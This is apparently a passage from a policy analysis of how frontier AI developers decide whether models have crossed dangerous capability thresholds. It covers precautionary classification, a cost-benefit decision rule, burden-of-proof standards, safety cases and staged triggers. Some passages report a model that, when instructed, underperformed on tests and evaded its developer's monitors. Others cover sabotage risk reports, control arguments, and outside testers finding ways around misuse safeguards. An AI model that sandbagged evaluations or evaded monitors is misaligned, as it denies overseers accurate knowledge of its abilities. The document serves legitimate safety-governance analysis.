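Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and prepare documents on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated the model as High, even though it acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High, which was that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm.

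OpenAI made this decision because its previous models had already been close to High and ChatGPT agent was a little better. If OpenAI had compared each model only with the one before, it might never have seen a gain large enough to count as crossing the threshold, even though several small gains together could put a model over it.

The test results partly supported this view. On open questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but lower than the median expert with a doctorate. On questions about practical knowledge that researchers rarely write down, it beat about 80% of such experts individually but not their consensus answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. On 15 virology questions that o3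 usually got wrong, ChatGPT agent did no better.

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They rated its knowledge as close to a specialist's, but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, whereas the High threshold concerns novices. The model also gave wrong details that could have led a partly experienced person to waste months of work.

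OpenAI tested novices directly, but the result is weak evidence about whether the threshold was crossed. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing two known agents, a toxin and a bacterium, using ordinary web search for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for the toxin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the bacterium. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. The high p-values, 0.95 and 0.99, suggest that the true effects were smaller than that. But the participants used a version of the product with safeguards, so a low score could mean either that the model lacked the capability the threshold concerns or that it refused to help.

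To meet the requirements of the High level, OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. It also ran all traffic through a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier identified biology content and a reasoning model then determined whether the user could see the answer. On deliberately difficult cases, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI chose this balance to miss fewer dangerous answers. Human reviewers could also ban users. The UK AI Security Institute found seven general methods of defeating early versions of the safeguards, and OpenAI patched them all.

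The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* recommended the classification as an example for other developers precisely because OpenAI had made it without definitive evidence. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections.

But the High level also requires stronger security for the model's weights, and outsiders had less evidence about that. The system card lists the kinds of controls OpenAI used without stating whether they met the High standard. The post *ChatGPT Agent*, by the analyst behind the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, criticised this omission and added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. Members of the public can test a misuse filter by trying to get past it, but they have no comparable way to test whether a company has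 secured its weights.

### Uses after 2025

Precautionary classification soon became routine for OpenAI. In August 2025, it classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, repeating its earlier explanation almost word for word. The company later said that in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in hacking.

Anthropic partly took this approach with its AI research threshold. It did not want to rely only on its increasingly subjective finding that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, so it also published a sabotage risk report, which assesses the danger that the model might secretly work against the company. Anthropic had promised such a report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the abilities of Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing two models is much easier than comparing a model with the threshold, because the company can run both models on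 the same tasks.

Applying the default to Astra in August 2026 would have meant a much heavier duty, the halt to development that OpenAI prescribes at the Critical level. While the company was still unsure whether Astra had reached that level, it paused only part of the work on the model. OpenAI reported on 18 August that many workloads were still paused and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

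OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company extended its internal monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. Later evidence justified this precaution. By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra needed stronger safeguards, it had already spent several weeks strengthening them. No later evidence has settled whether the biological classifications were correct, and whether they were worthwhile is a separate question.

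### How likely a crossing must be

A simple decision rule makes the reasoning behind these cases explicit. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, L the harm they would avert if the model is above the threshold, and p the probability that it is. Applying the safeguards costs C whether or not the model is above. Leaving them out costs nothing if the model is below and L if it is above, so the expected loss is p × L. Applying them is the cheaper choice when C is less than p × L, or

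p > C/L

For Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, six of 25 novices succeeded and the threshold was 30%. If every success rate seemed equally likely before the trial, there is about a 30% chance that Heron's true rate is above the threshold. Safeguards would then be worth applying if the harm they would avert in that case is more than about 3.4 times their cost.

L is easy to exaggerate. Suppose that an attack would do $200 billion of damage, that a model above the threshold would raise the chance of such an attack by one percentage point, and that safeguards would prevent half of this increase. L is then $1 billion. If the safeguards cost $100 million, the developer should apply them when the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 10%. Someone who used the full $200 billion as L would apply them at any chance above 0.05%.

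The cost of a false alarm, C, is often smaller than it looks. If a developer expects its next model to need the safeguards anyway, a false alarm adds only the expense of having them some months early. By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to prepare ASL-3 before it had finished testing Opus 4 makes sense.

The rule can also produce opposite decisions from the same central estimate. Suppose a threshold lies at a time horizon of 40 hours, the median estimate for a model is 12 hours, and the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. The natural logarithm of 40/12 is about 1.20. If the standard deviation on this scale is 0.66, the threshold is 1.82 standard deviations above the median, and the chance that the model is above it is about 3.4%. If the standard deviation is 0.35, the threshold is 3.44 standard deviations above the median, and the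 chance is about 0.03%.

If L is 50 times C, the developer should act when the chance exceeds 1/50, or 2%. It should apply the safeguards in the first case but not in the second, although its best guess is 12 hours in both. The wider spread is realistic because it makes the top of the 95% range about 13 times the bottom, the same ratio as in METR's published interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

Other assumptions matter as much as the width.

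| Median horizon | Assumed uncertainty | Chance of exceeding 40 hours | Safeguards if L is 50 times C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | Lognormal, standard deviation 0.66 | 3.4% | Yes |
| 12 h | Lognormal, standard deviation 0.35 | 0.03% | No |
| 8 h 20 min | Lognormal, standard deviation 0.66 | 0.9% | No |
| 12 h | Heavier tails, same 95% range as the second row | 0.6% | No |

The third row uses the median that METR's best-predicting curve gave for Opus 4.6, so the choice of curve alone can reverse the decision. The last row uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does. It has the same median and 95% range as the second row, from 6 to 24 hours, but makes a crossing about 20 times as likely. If L were 200 times C, the developer would have to act when the probability of a crossing was above 0.5%, and the shape of the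 tail would determine whether it was. METR's old suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its results could not have shown which shape was right.

Developers have no probability distribution for biological thresholds, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a probability for its 2025 decision. The rule is still useful without one. A committee that agrees that L is at least 50 times C needs to decide only whether the chance of crossing is above 2%, which is easier than estimating it. Setting a required confidence level also implies a ratio of L to C, whether or not the person setting it has considered one. If a developer must be 95% sure that a model is below the threshold, it must act whenever the chance of crossing exceeds 5%, which makes sense if L is about 20 times C.

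### The precautionary principle and its critics

Environmental law has dealt with this problem for longer. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version of the precautionary principle. It rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but it does not require anyone to act, and it covers only cost-effective measures. Strong versions require protective action whenever an activity might cause serious harm, or place the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

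Treating a threshold as crossed whenever a crossing "cannot be ruled out" is a strong version of the precautionary principle, so it is open to the objection that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Sunstein argued that strong precaution forbids every option, including precaution itself, because regulation and inaction both carry risks of serious harm. In his view, people think the principle guides them only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

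AI safeguards can also cause harm. A filter that blocks dangerous biology may slow down vaccine development. Delaying Astra kept a powerful tool from attackers but also from defenders, and OpenAI wants such models to help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers find them. A cautious company that pauses may lose ground to a careless one. Nobody can rule out that one of these effects would, in some circumstances, lead to many deaths. If that possibility is enough to require precaution, the developer must both apply the safeguards and refrain from applying them.

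The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that this contradiction comes from leaving the principle unspecified. A usable version has to state how serious the harm must be, how much evidence of it is necessary, and which precaution follows. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportional, which means it must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same standards of harm and evidence don't also rule it out. It is efficient if it has the lowest cost among the consistent options.

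The safeguards for Opus 4 do well by these standards. Anthropic had specific evidence of danger: the model performed much better than Sonnet 3.7, and outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. There was no comparable evidence that a narrow filter on biological weapons would cause mass casualties. The filter was also less burdensome than withholding the model, and exemptions for vetted organisations reduced the burden further.

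Steel's reply does not justify a default that applies whenever a crossing cannot be ruled out. Very little can be ruled out, so a standard of evidence that low would also count against most precautions. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI have followed a narrower default. Each company acted when it could not rule out a crossing and also had some positive sign of one, such as a clear improvement on relevant tests. Requiring a positive sign matters more when the precaution is more burdensome. Halting development delays every benefit of a model, so a halt is harder to justify under the same standard, and a developer should want stronger evidence before it stops work than before it adds a filter.

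Sunstein's objection is weaker against the C/L rule, because C can include all the harms that the safeguards cause, from delayed research to falling behind competitors. But the rule needs numbers, or at least a ratio of C to L. Steel's conditions can guide a decision when people can describe the harms but cannot put a probability on them, as is usually the case with biological weapons.

### Whether the precaution ever ends

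Both companies presented their precautions as provisional, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove ASL-3 from Opus 4 if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It is hard to see what evidence would have justified removing it, because Opus 4 had already scored within the acceptable range in the planning trial and Anthropic had applied ASL-3 anyway.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that a stronger model is available by the time they finish, and evidence that the older model is low-risk does little to show that the newer one is. Nine months after activating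 its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic was still using and improving them.

A better model may also be harder to place below a threshold because it may be better at hiding what it can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests without being caught, the model was able to evade the company's monitors. This is evidence of what Astra can do when instructed, not of what it does on its own, and OpenAI also found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. Still, a low score is weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold if the model could have produced that score deliberately without anyone noticing.

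How much a false alarm matters depends on whether models eventually cross the threshold. If they do, the developer has only put its safeguards in place early. But if novices still fail because they lack something models cannot provide, such as manual skill in the laboratory, the false alarm could last indefinitely. OpenAI's argument about small steps could also prolong it, because the argument applies to the next model as well as it did to ChatGPT agent, however far away the threshold is. A permanent filter on a narrow subject may be tolerable, but a permanent halt would amount to a ban that nobody had decided to impose.

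### How the default affects measurement

Because the default requires safeguards when developers can't rule out a crossing, it should give them a reason to pay for better tests. In the example of the 40-hour threshold, with a 3.4% chance of crossing and L at 50 times C, the developer applies the safeguards and pays C. A perfect test would let it apply them only when the model was above the threshold, saving about 97% of C on average. With a 0.03% chance, the developer applies no safeguards, and a perfect test would be worth only about 1.4% of C. If the rule instead required safeguards only after a crossing was proven, a company that cares only about avoiding duties would gain nothing from testing, because tests could only create duties for it.

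Under this default, however, a developer benefits from a narrow interval even if the interval is wrong. OpenAI calculated its 95% intervals for ChatGPT agent by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. The company warned that this can make the intervals too narrow, because it ignores how much the result depends on which problems are in the test. METR also resamples the tasks, which generally gives wider intervals. A developer could therefore escape a duty by switching methods, without learning anything new about its model. The rule needs to specify how to calculate the uncertainty and how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities.

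Once a developer has accepted the duties, it again has less reason to measure. If it expects a laboratory trial to confirm that its model is dangerous, the trial would cost money without changing its own safeguards. But other people may need the result. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had reached a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it reported in 2026 that its uncertainty had left it with a weak case. It could protect its own models without knowing whether they had crossed the threshold, but it could not show competitors that theirs needed the same protection.

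## Requiring the developer to prove that a model is safe

Under a precautionary default, the duties apply when the evidence is inconclusive, and the developer bears the cost of meeting them. The default does not specify who must produce the evidence or how strong it must be. A developer that accepts the duties therefore never has to test its model, and one that wants to avoid them may need only a single weak test if nobody has defined what counts as ruling a threshold out. Placing the full burden of proof on the developer means settling these questions in advance.

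American law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer of a new medicine. The manufacturer must run the trials and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works, and a drug with inconclusive results stays off the market. A similar rule for Heron, the hypothetical model tested on novices, might require the developer to run the trial and show with 90% confidence that the true success rate is below 30%. If the trial didn't show this, the developer couldn't release the model without safeguards. If a regulator had to run the trial instead, the developer would have a reason to help only if an inconclusive result counted against the developer.

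### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its list of prespecified tests with a requirement for an affirmative case. It explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or set a stricter limit than the danger justified. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

The new case had four parts. Anthropic had to map the most likely and most serious ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and argue convincingly that it had not missed any that carried substantial risk. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills needed to contribute in those ways. It had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit those skills from a version without safety training. Finally, it had to make an informal forecast of whether more training or better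 elicitation would change the results before the next full assessment.

Together, these had to establish that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without a surprising advance in widely available methods for improving finished models. If Anthropic could not show this, its precautionary default applied. The policy covered every part of the burden of proof, but it expressed the standard in words such as "compelling" and "strong", and left two Anthropic officers to decide whether a case met it.

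If Anthropic could not show that a model was unable to replace an entry-level AI researcher, it did not necessarily have to stop the model. The 2025 policy instead required an affirmative case that the company had identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and had reduced them to an acceptable level.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" against catastrophe once its models reach a threshold. For known biological weapons, the developer would argue that its products, or its weights if stolen, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development until it has a strong argument only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a model that crosses its AI research threshold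 and a clear lead over its competitors. A failed argument usually has no automatic consequences under this policy, although it triggered duties under the 2025 version.

### How a safety case works

Anthropic based its 2024 approach partly on safety cases, which engineers have long used for dangerous systems. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The paper notes that six British industries use the method, and suggests that an AI developer might have to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below, for example, 0.1%.

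A safety case connects each piece of evidence to the conclusion through a chain of smaller claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies this structure to hacking. The developer starts with the claim that its model's hacking abilities pose no unacceptable risk, and breaks it down by the ways an attacker could use the model. For each way, the developer designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the real attack. A model that can't do the proxy task should also be unable to carry out the attack. The developer then sets the conditions of each test and adds the results. A critic can follow the reasoning from a failed task up to the conclusion and challenge whichever step looks weakest.

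Clymer and colleagues divide the possible arguments into four kinds, and compare the AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant | Testers missed an ability, or the system gains one later |
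| Control | The system could not cause one, given the safeguards around it | The robber is in jail | A user or the system gets past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one, but will not | The robber does not steal | The system behaves differently in use than in tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The head of the security service vouches for it | The adviser is mistaken or dishonest |

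Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 support a control argument. The company had to show that terrorists were unlikely to get dangerous help from the model by evading its classifiers or stealing its weights, but not that the model would be harmless in their hands.

### Why inability arguments fail first

The easiest and most convincing way to argue that a weak model is safe is to show that it is unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer would not need a monitoring system to make this case for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as weak for more powerful systems. They expect any system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy to have at least some dangerous abilities, such as copying itself across the internet and earning enough money to keep running.

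A developer's argument that a model is below a capability threshold can fail while the model is still below it, because developers rule out the threshold with easier tasks, which a model may pass first. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on a test suite that used scaled-down versions of its own research projects would rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a score above 0.6 did not mean that the model had crossed the threshold, only that the question needed closer scrutiny.

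An inability argument also needs several premises to hold at once. In the version that Clymer and colleagues set out:

- the proxy tasks are a good guide to the real danger;
- the model fails them even after training on human demonstrations;
- that training reliably brings out what the model can do;
- the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use;
- the testers are about as good as attackers at finding dangerous uses.

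If each premise has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99.8% sure of each premise. (This is the chance that the argument is sound. The chance that the model is safe is higher, because a model may be harmless even if one of the premises is false.)

It is particularly hard to be sure that testers have brought out a strong model's full ability. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to speed up some low-level code, the model made it 190 times faster with the company's standard scaffolding and 427 times faster with experimental scaffolding. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold improvement and 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one, so changing the scaffolding moved the result from just under a working day of expert work to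 more than a working week.

As risks become harder to rule out, Anthropic expects safety arguments to rely more on restricting and monitoring what models do, and on evidence that they are not inclined to deceive or sabotage. These arguments can work for a capable model, but a monitor is useful only if the model and its users cannot evade it, so the developer must still show that something is beyond their ability. Clymer and colleagues also thought that the main arguments for trusting advanced systems would probably require fundamental advances in research.

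### METR's review of Anthropic's argument on automated research

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) relied on an inability argument at the point where such arguments become difficult. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was "very low", because the model could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company and was therefore far from automating AI research as a whole. It also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, so a model that could not automate AI research was unlikely to automate those either. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, tested this reasoning claim by claim.

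Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The company asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. At first, 11 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

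That count was wrong. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, and Anthropic had treated the missing answer as a no. METR pointed out that 15 people had actually put the chance below 50% and one had not answered directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it dropped this criticism from an updated version of its review.

The correction would not have made the survey much more informative. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. In the earlier example where L was 50 times C, a developer should act on any chance above 2%, but this survey could not distinguish 1% from 49%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

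METR also thought the survey might have encouraged low answers. Staff could see from the title and opening line that the survey would help to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. METR, which saw only summaries of these conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

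A better-designed survey might still have been unreliable, because people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. METR especially doubted that staff who had spent little time using a model could estimate what it might do with better scaffolding.

The argument also had gaps that a survey could not resolve. Anthropic did not show that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other fields, although METR thought this was probably true. It also treated full automation as the point of danger, but progress could accelerate enough to create the same risks if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

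| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
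| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR accepted the conclusion despite doubting the step that led to it, because it had other evidence. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. The public had also been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field. Anthropic had privately shared further information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

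### The difference between being safe and having shown it

According to METR, Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause this kind of catastrophe, but Anthropic had not shown this. The months of public use are evidence only of whether the model was safe, not of whether Anthropic had shown it. That evidence did not exist in February, and a developer that relies on it has to release a model to find out whether releasing it was acceptable.

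An inadequate safety argument does no direct harm when the model is in fact safe, but it is a problem for the next model, when nobody yet knows whether that model is safe. An argument is useful as evidence only if it would probably have failed for a dangerous model, and a survey that gives the same result at 1% and 49% fails that test. Anthropic seems to have recognised part of the problem, since it described its case for ruling out the entry-level threshold in the system card as "more tenuous than for any previous model".

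Under a strict burden of proof, a safe model without adequate evidence faces the same restrictions as a dangerous one. For Opus 4.6, these restrictions would have added little work. The 2025 policy's entry-level threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had in place, and an affirmative case about misaligned goals, which its sabotage risk report provided. At a threshold that requires a halt, the same lack of evidence would have much more serious consequences, because the developer would have to halt even if the model were safe.

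### Objections to a burden of proof

Testing cannot establish for certain that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but tests that fail to bring the ability out can make it unlikely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and that testers would bring it out nine times in ten if it were there. If they fail, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If they would have succeeded only half the time, it falls to about 11%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how good the testers are. A developer can estimate this by hiding a known ability in a model and asking testers to find it, but the result may not apply to a stronger model that is better at hiding its abilities. If the uncertainty remains too great, the developer can still try to make a control argument instead.

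A convincing argument may also be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although contractors had recently written a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. He proposed "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a risk case for each AI system, and that evaluators weigh it against the developer's safety case, as in a trial.

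*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise recommends a systematic search for "defeaters", reasons a step in the argument might fail, with help from people outside the company. METR found one when it pointed out that AI could dramatically accelerate research without fully automating it. Specialists in safety assurance have also criticised how AI developers use the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that the AI literature misunderstands parts of the reasoning behind safety cases, and proposes returning to the foundational methods of older safety-critical industries.

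Outside critics also need a standard for judging a developer's argument, and there is no agreed one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found no standardised guidelines for how AI developers should assess confidence in a safety case, and said that credible numerical estimates are very difficult to obtain. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case but does not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and believes that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

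For now, the developer largely judges its own case for safety. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that it had made "a sufficiently strong argument" that its models would not carry out catastrophic sabotage. METR provided an outside check by reviewing the section on automated research, but Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and METR wants future reviews to have no such veto.

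A vague standard also lets a developer switch to a different kind of evidence when the original evidence becomes inconvenient. Anthropic had set a score in advance for its research tests, and Opus 4.6 exceeded it. A survey then became the main evidence. Anthropic had not set a level for the survey in advance, though it broadly expected a model over the threshold to receive many positive answers across most of the company's research areas. Clymer and colleagues recommend turning guidelines into fixed standards where possible, but Anthropic had good reasons for abandoning fixed tests in 2024. A developer could still choose its own tests while stating, before seeing any results, how confident it has to be and what it will do if its argument falls short.

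## Adding obligations in stages as evidence accumulates

A developer that commits in advance to a response can set several triggers, each with its own duty, rather than choose between doing nothing and doing everything. An easily obtained warning sign starts closer testing, stronger evidence starts work on safeguards, and a finding about the threshold itself brings the full safeguards into force. After the inconclusive trial of Heron, in which six of 25 novices succeeded, such a rule would require the developer to test a larger group and begin building safeguards in the meantime.

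Anthropic has considered this approach for its AI research threshold, which it has found difficult to define. It wrote in the July 2026 version of its policy that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding duties "may be sensible", but it did not define any.

### Matching the cost of a duty to the evidence

The rule for applying safeguards, p > C/L, sets a different minimum probability for each duty because each has its own cost and benefit. In the earlier example, safeguards that cost $100 million and would avert $1 billion of expected harm were worth applying when the chance of a crossing exceeded 10%.

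Suppose that a round of closer testing costs $2 million and detects nine in ten threshold crossings. Each detection saves $900 million in averted harm, after subtracting the cost of the safeguards. If the tests rarely raise false alarms, they are worth running when the chance of a crossing is above about 0.25%. Suppose also that preparing the safeguards early costs an extra $20 million. A developer that needs them but hasn't prepared them would have to hold its model back for four months and lose $400 million. Early preparation is then worthwhile when the chance of needing the safeguards is above 5%.

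A single trigger cannot suit all three duties. If the developer waited until the chance reached 10% before doing anything, it would skip cheap tests at 3% that would be well worth their cost. If it did everything at 0.25%, it would spend $100 million on safeguards to avert $2.5 million of expected harm.

Adding obligations in stages also reduces what a company loses by taking a worrying result seriously. Managers who know that a high score will halt development have a strong motive to explain the score away. They have much less reason to do so if the score only commits them to another month of testing.

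### Buffers, checkpoints and alerts in the frameworks

The safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy was an early version of this idea. The company tested its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and meant its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold rise away from danger. If a model narrowly passed one round, its effective compute could therefore rise fourfold before the next and still leave it a 1.5-fold rise away from danger.

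Anthropic could not confidently predict what a model with six times the effective compute would be able to do, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic removed the sixfold figure in October 2024, explaining that evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

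In the same revision, Anthropic turned its threshold for a model's ability to act autonomously, including copying itself and adapting to new conditions, into a "checkpoint". Originally, a model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. After the change, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on those safeguards. Anthropic had come to believe that the abilities it first considered did not justify ASL-3 protections.

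Karnofsky, whose essay set out the if-then form of these commitments, also proposed pairing "tripwires", capabilities that would call for strong safeguards, with tests that are easier to run. A developer can then define the tripwire by the real danger, even if testing for it directly is expensive, and use the easier test to decide when the direct test is worth running.

Google DeepMind has developed the most elaborate set of lower triggers. In the first version of its framework, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, using "early warning evaluations" with a buffer to cover the time between rounds. The April 2026 version sets no fixed compute multiple. Google DeepMind now runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions if their capabilities have increased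 enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close it is to the main threshold and draws up a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. "Tracked capability levels", introduced in April, cover harm that would be "significant" but not "severe". At these levels, the company applies safeguards in proportion to the risk but does not have to write a safety case, as it does at a main threshold. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that by October the company was assessing a new model separately against the tracked and main levels.

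Google DeepMind's hacking alert, which is set below its main threshold, has led to extra testing. According to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the first models to reach the alert, and Gemini 3 Pro was still above it in November 2025. Because of the alert, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3.1 Pro additional hacking tests in February 2026 and found that it was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the main threshold.

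In May, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) that it had mostly relied on the assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the new model was not meaningfully more capable in the areas the framework covers. It did test the new model directly for hacking. Google DeepMind had therefore responded to the alert with some extra testing and continued safeguards, but had not delayed either model until someone settled whether it was dangerous.

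### How quickly models use up a buffer

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) explains the assumption behind these alerts: if a model does not reach an alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the main threshold. Whether this assumption is correct depends on how far apart the two thresholds are, how often the company tests and how fast its models improve.

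METR's estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months makes it possible to calculate the distance needed. Over t months, horizons grow by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

Six months between tests allows growth by a factor of about 3.2, and an 11-week assessment (about 2.5 months) allows a factor of about 1.6. To set a warning level that protects the hypothetical 40-hour threshold, the developer divides 40 by the growth it has to allow for. The table includes consecutive delays, and its last column shows the warning level if the doubling time fell to 1.8 months.

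| Delay to cover | Growth at the current pace | Warning level for a 40-hour threshold | Warning level if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 11-week assessment | 1.6 times | 24.6 h | 15.1 h |
| Three months between tests | 1.8 times | 22.4 h | 12.6 h |
| Six months between tests | 3.2 times | 12.6 h | 4.0 h |
| Six months, then an 11-week assessment | 5.2 times | 7.7 h | 1.5 h |
| The same, then four months to build safeguards | 11.2 times | 3.6 h | 19 min |

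A buffer that covers only the gap between tests is too small, because models keep improving while the developer assesses the result and builds its safeguards. A developer that does these things one after another, on a six-month schedule, has to begin when its best model has a horizon of 3.6 hours, about a year before a model reaches 40 hours. If progress became twice as fast, the required buffer would be squared, from a factor of 11 to about 125. This matters most for AI research thresholds, because a model close to one may be speeding up the research that produces its successors.

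Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate. Anthropic, however, originally tested every three months and found that this pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It once finished a round three days late to improve its elicitation, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

At the current pace, going back to testing every three months instead of every six would reduce the growth in time horizon that a developer must allow for between tests from 3.2 times to 1.8. But the developer would gain nothing if hurried testing could make a model's horizon look 1.8 times shorter than a thorough test would. Developers would do better to run a cheap test often and reserve the thorough test for models that do well on the cheap one.

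The calculation also assumes that a longer time horizon is a good guide to the danger in question. Biology has no comparable growth rate. Google DeepMind combines multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, expert testing and other evidence into a "holistic, expert-led decision", which doesn't produce a number that can be divided by 3.2. An alert for biology therefore depends on an expert's opinion of how far the current model is from being dangerous.

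### A worked ladder for a 40-hour threshold

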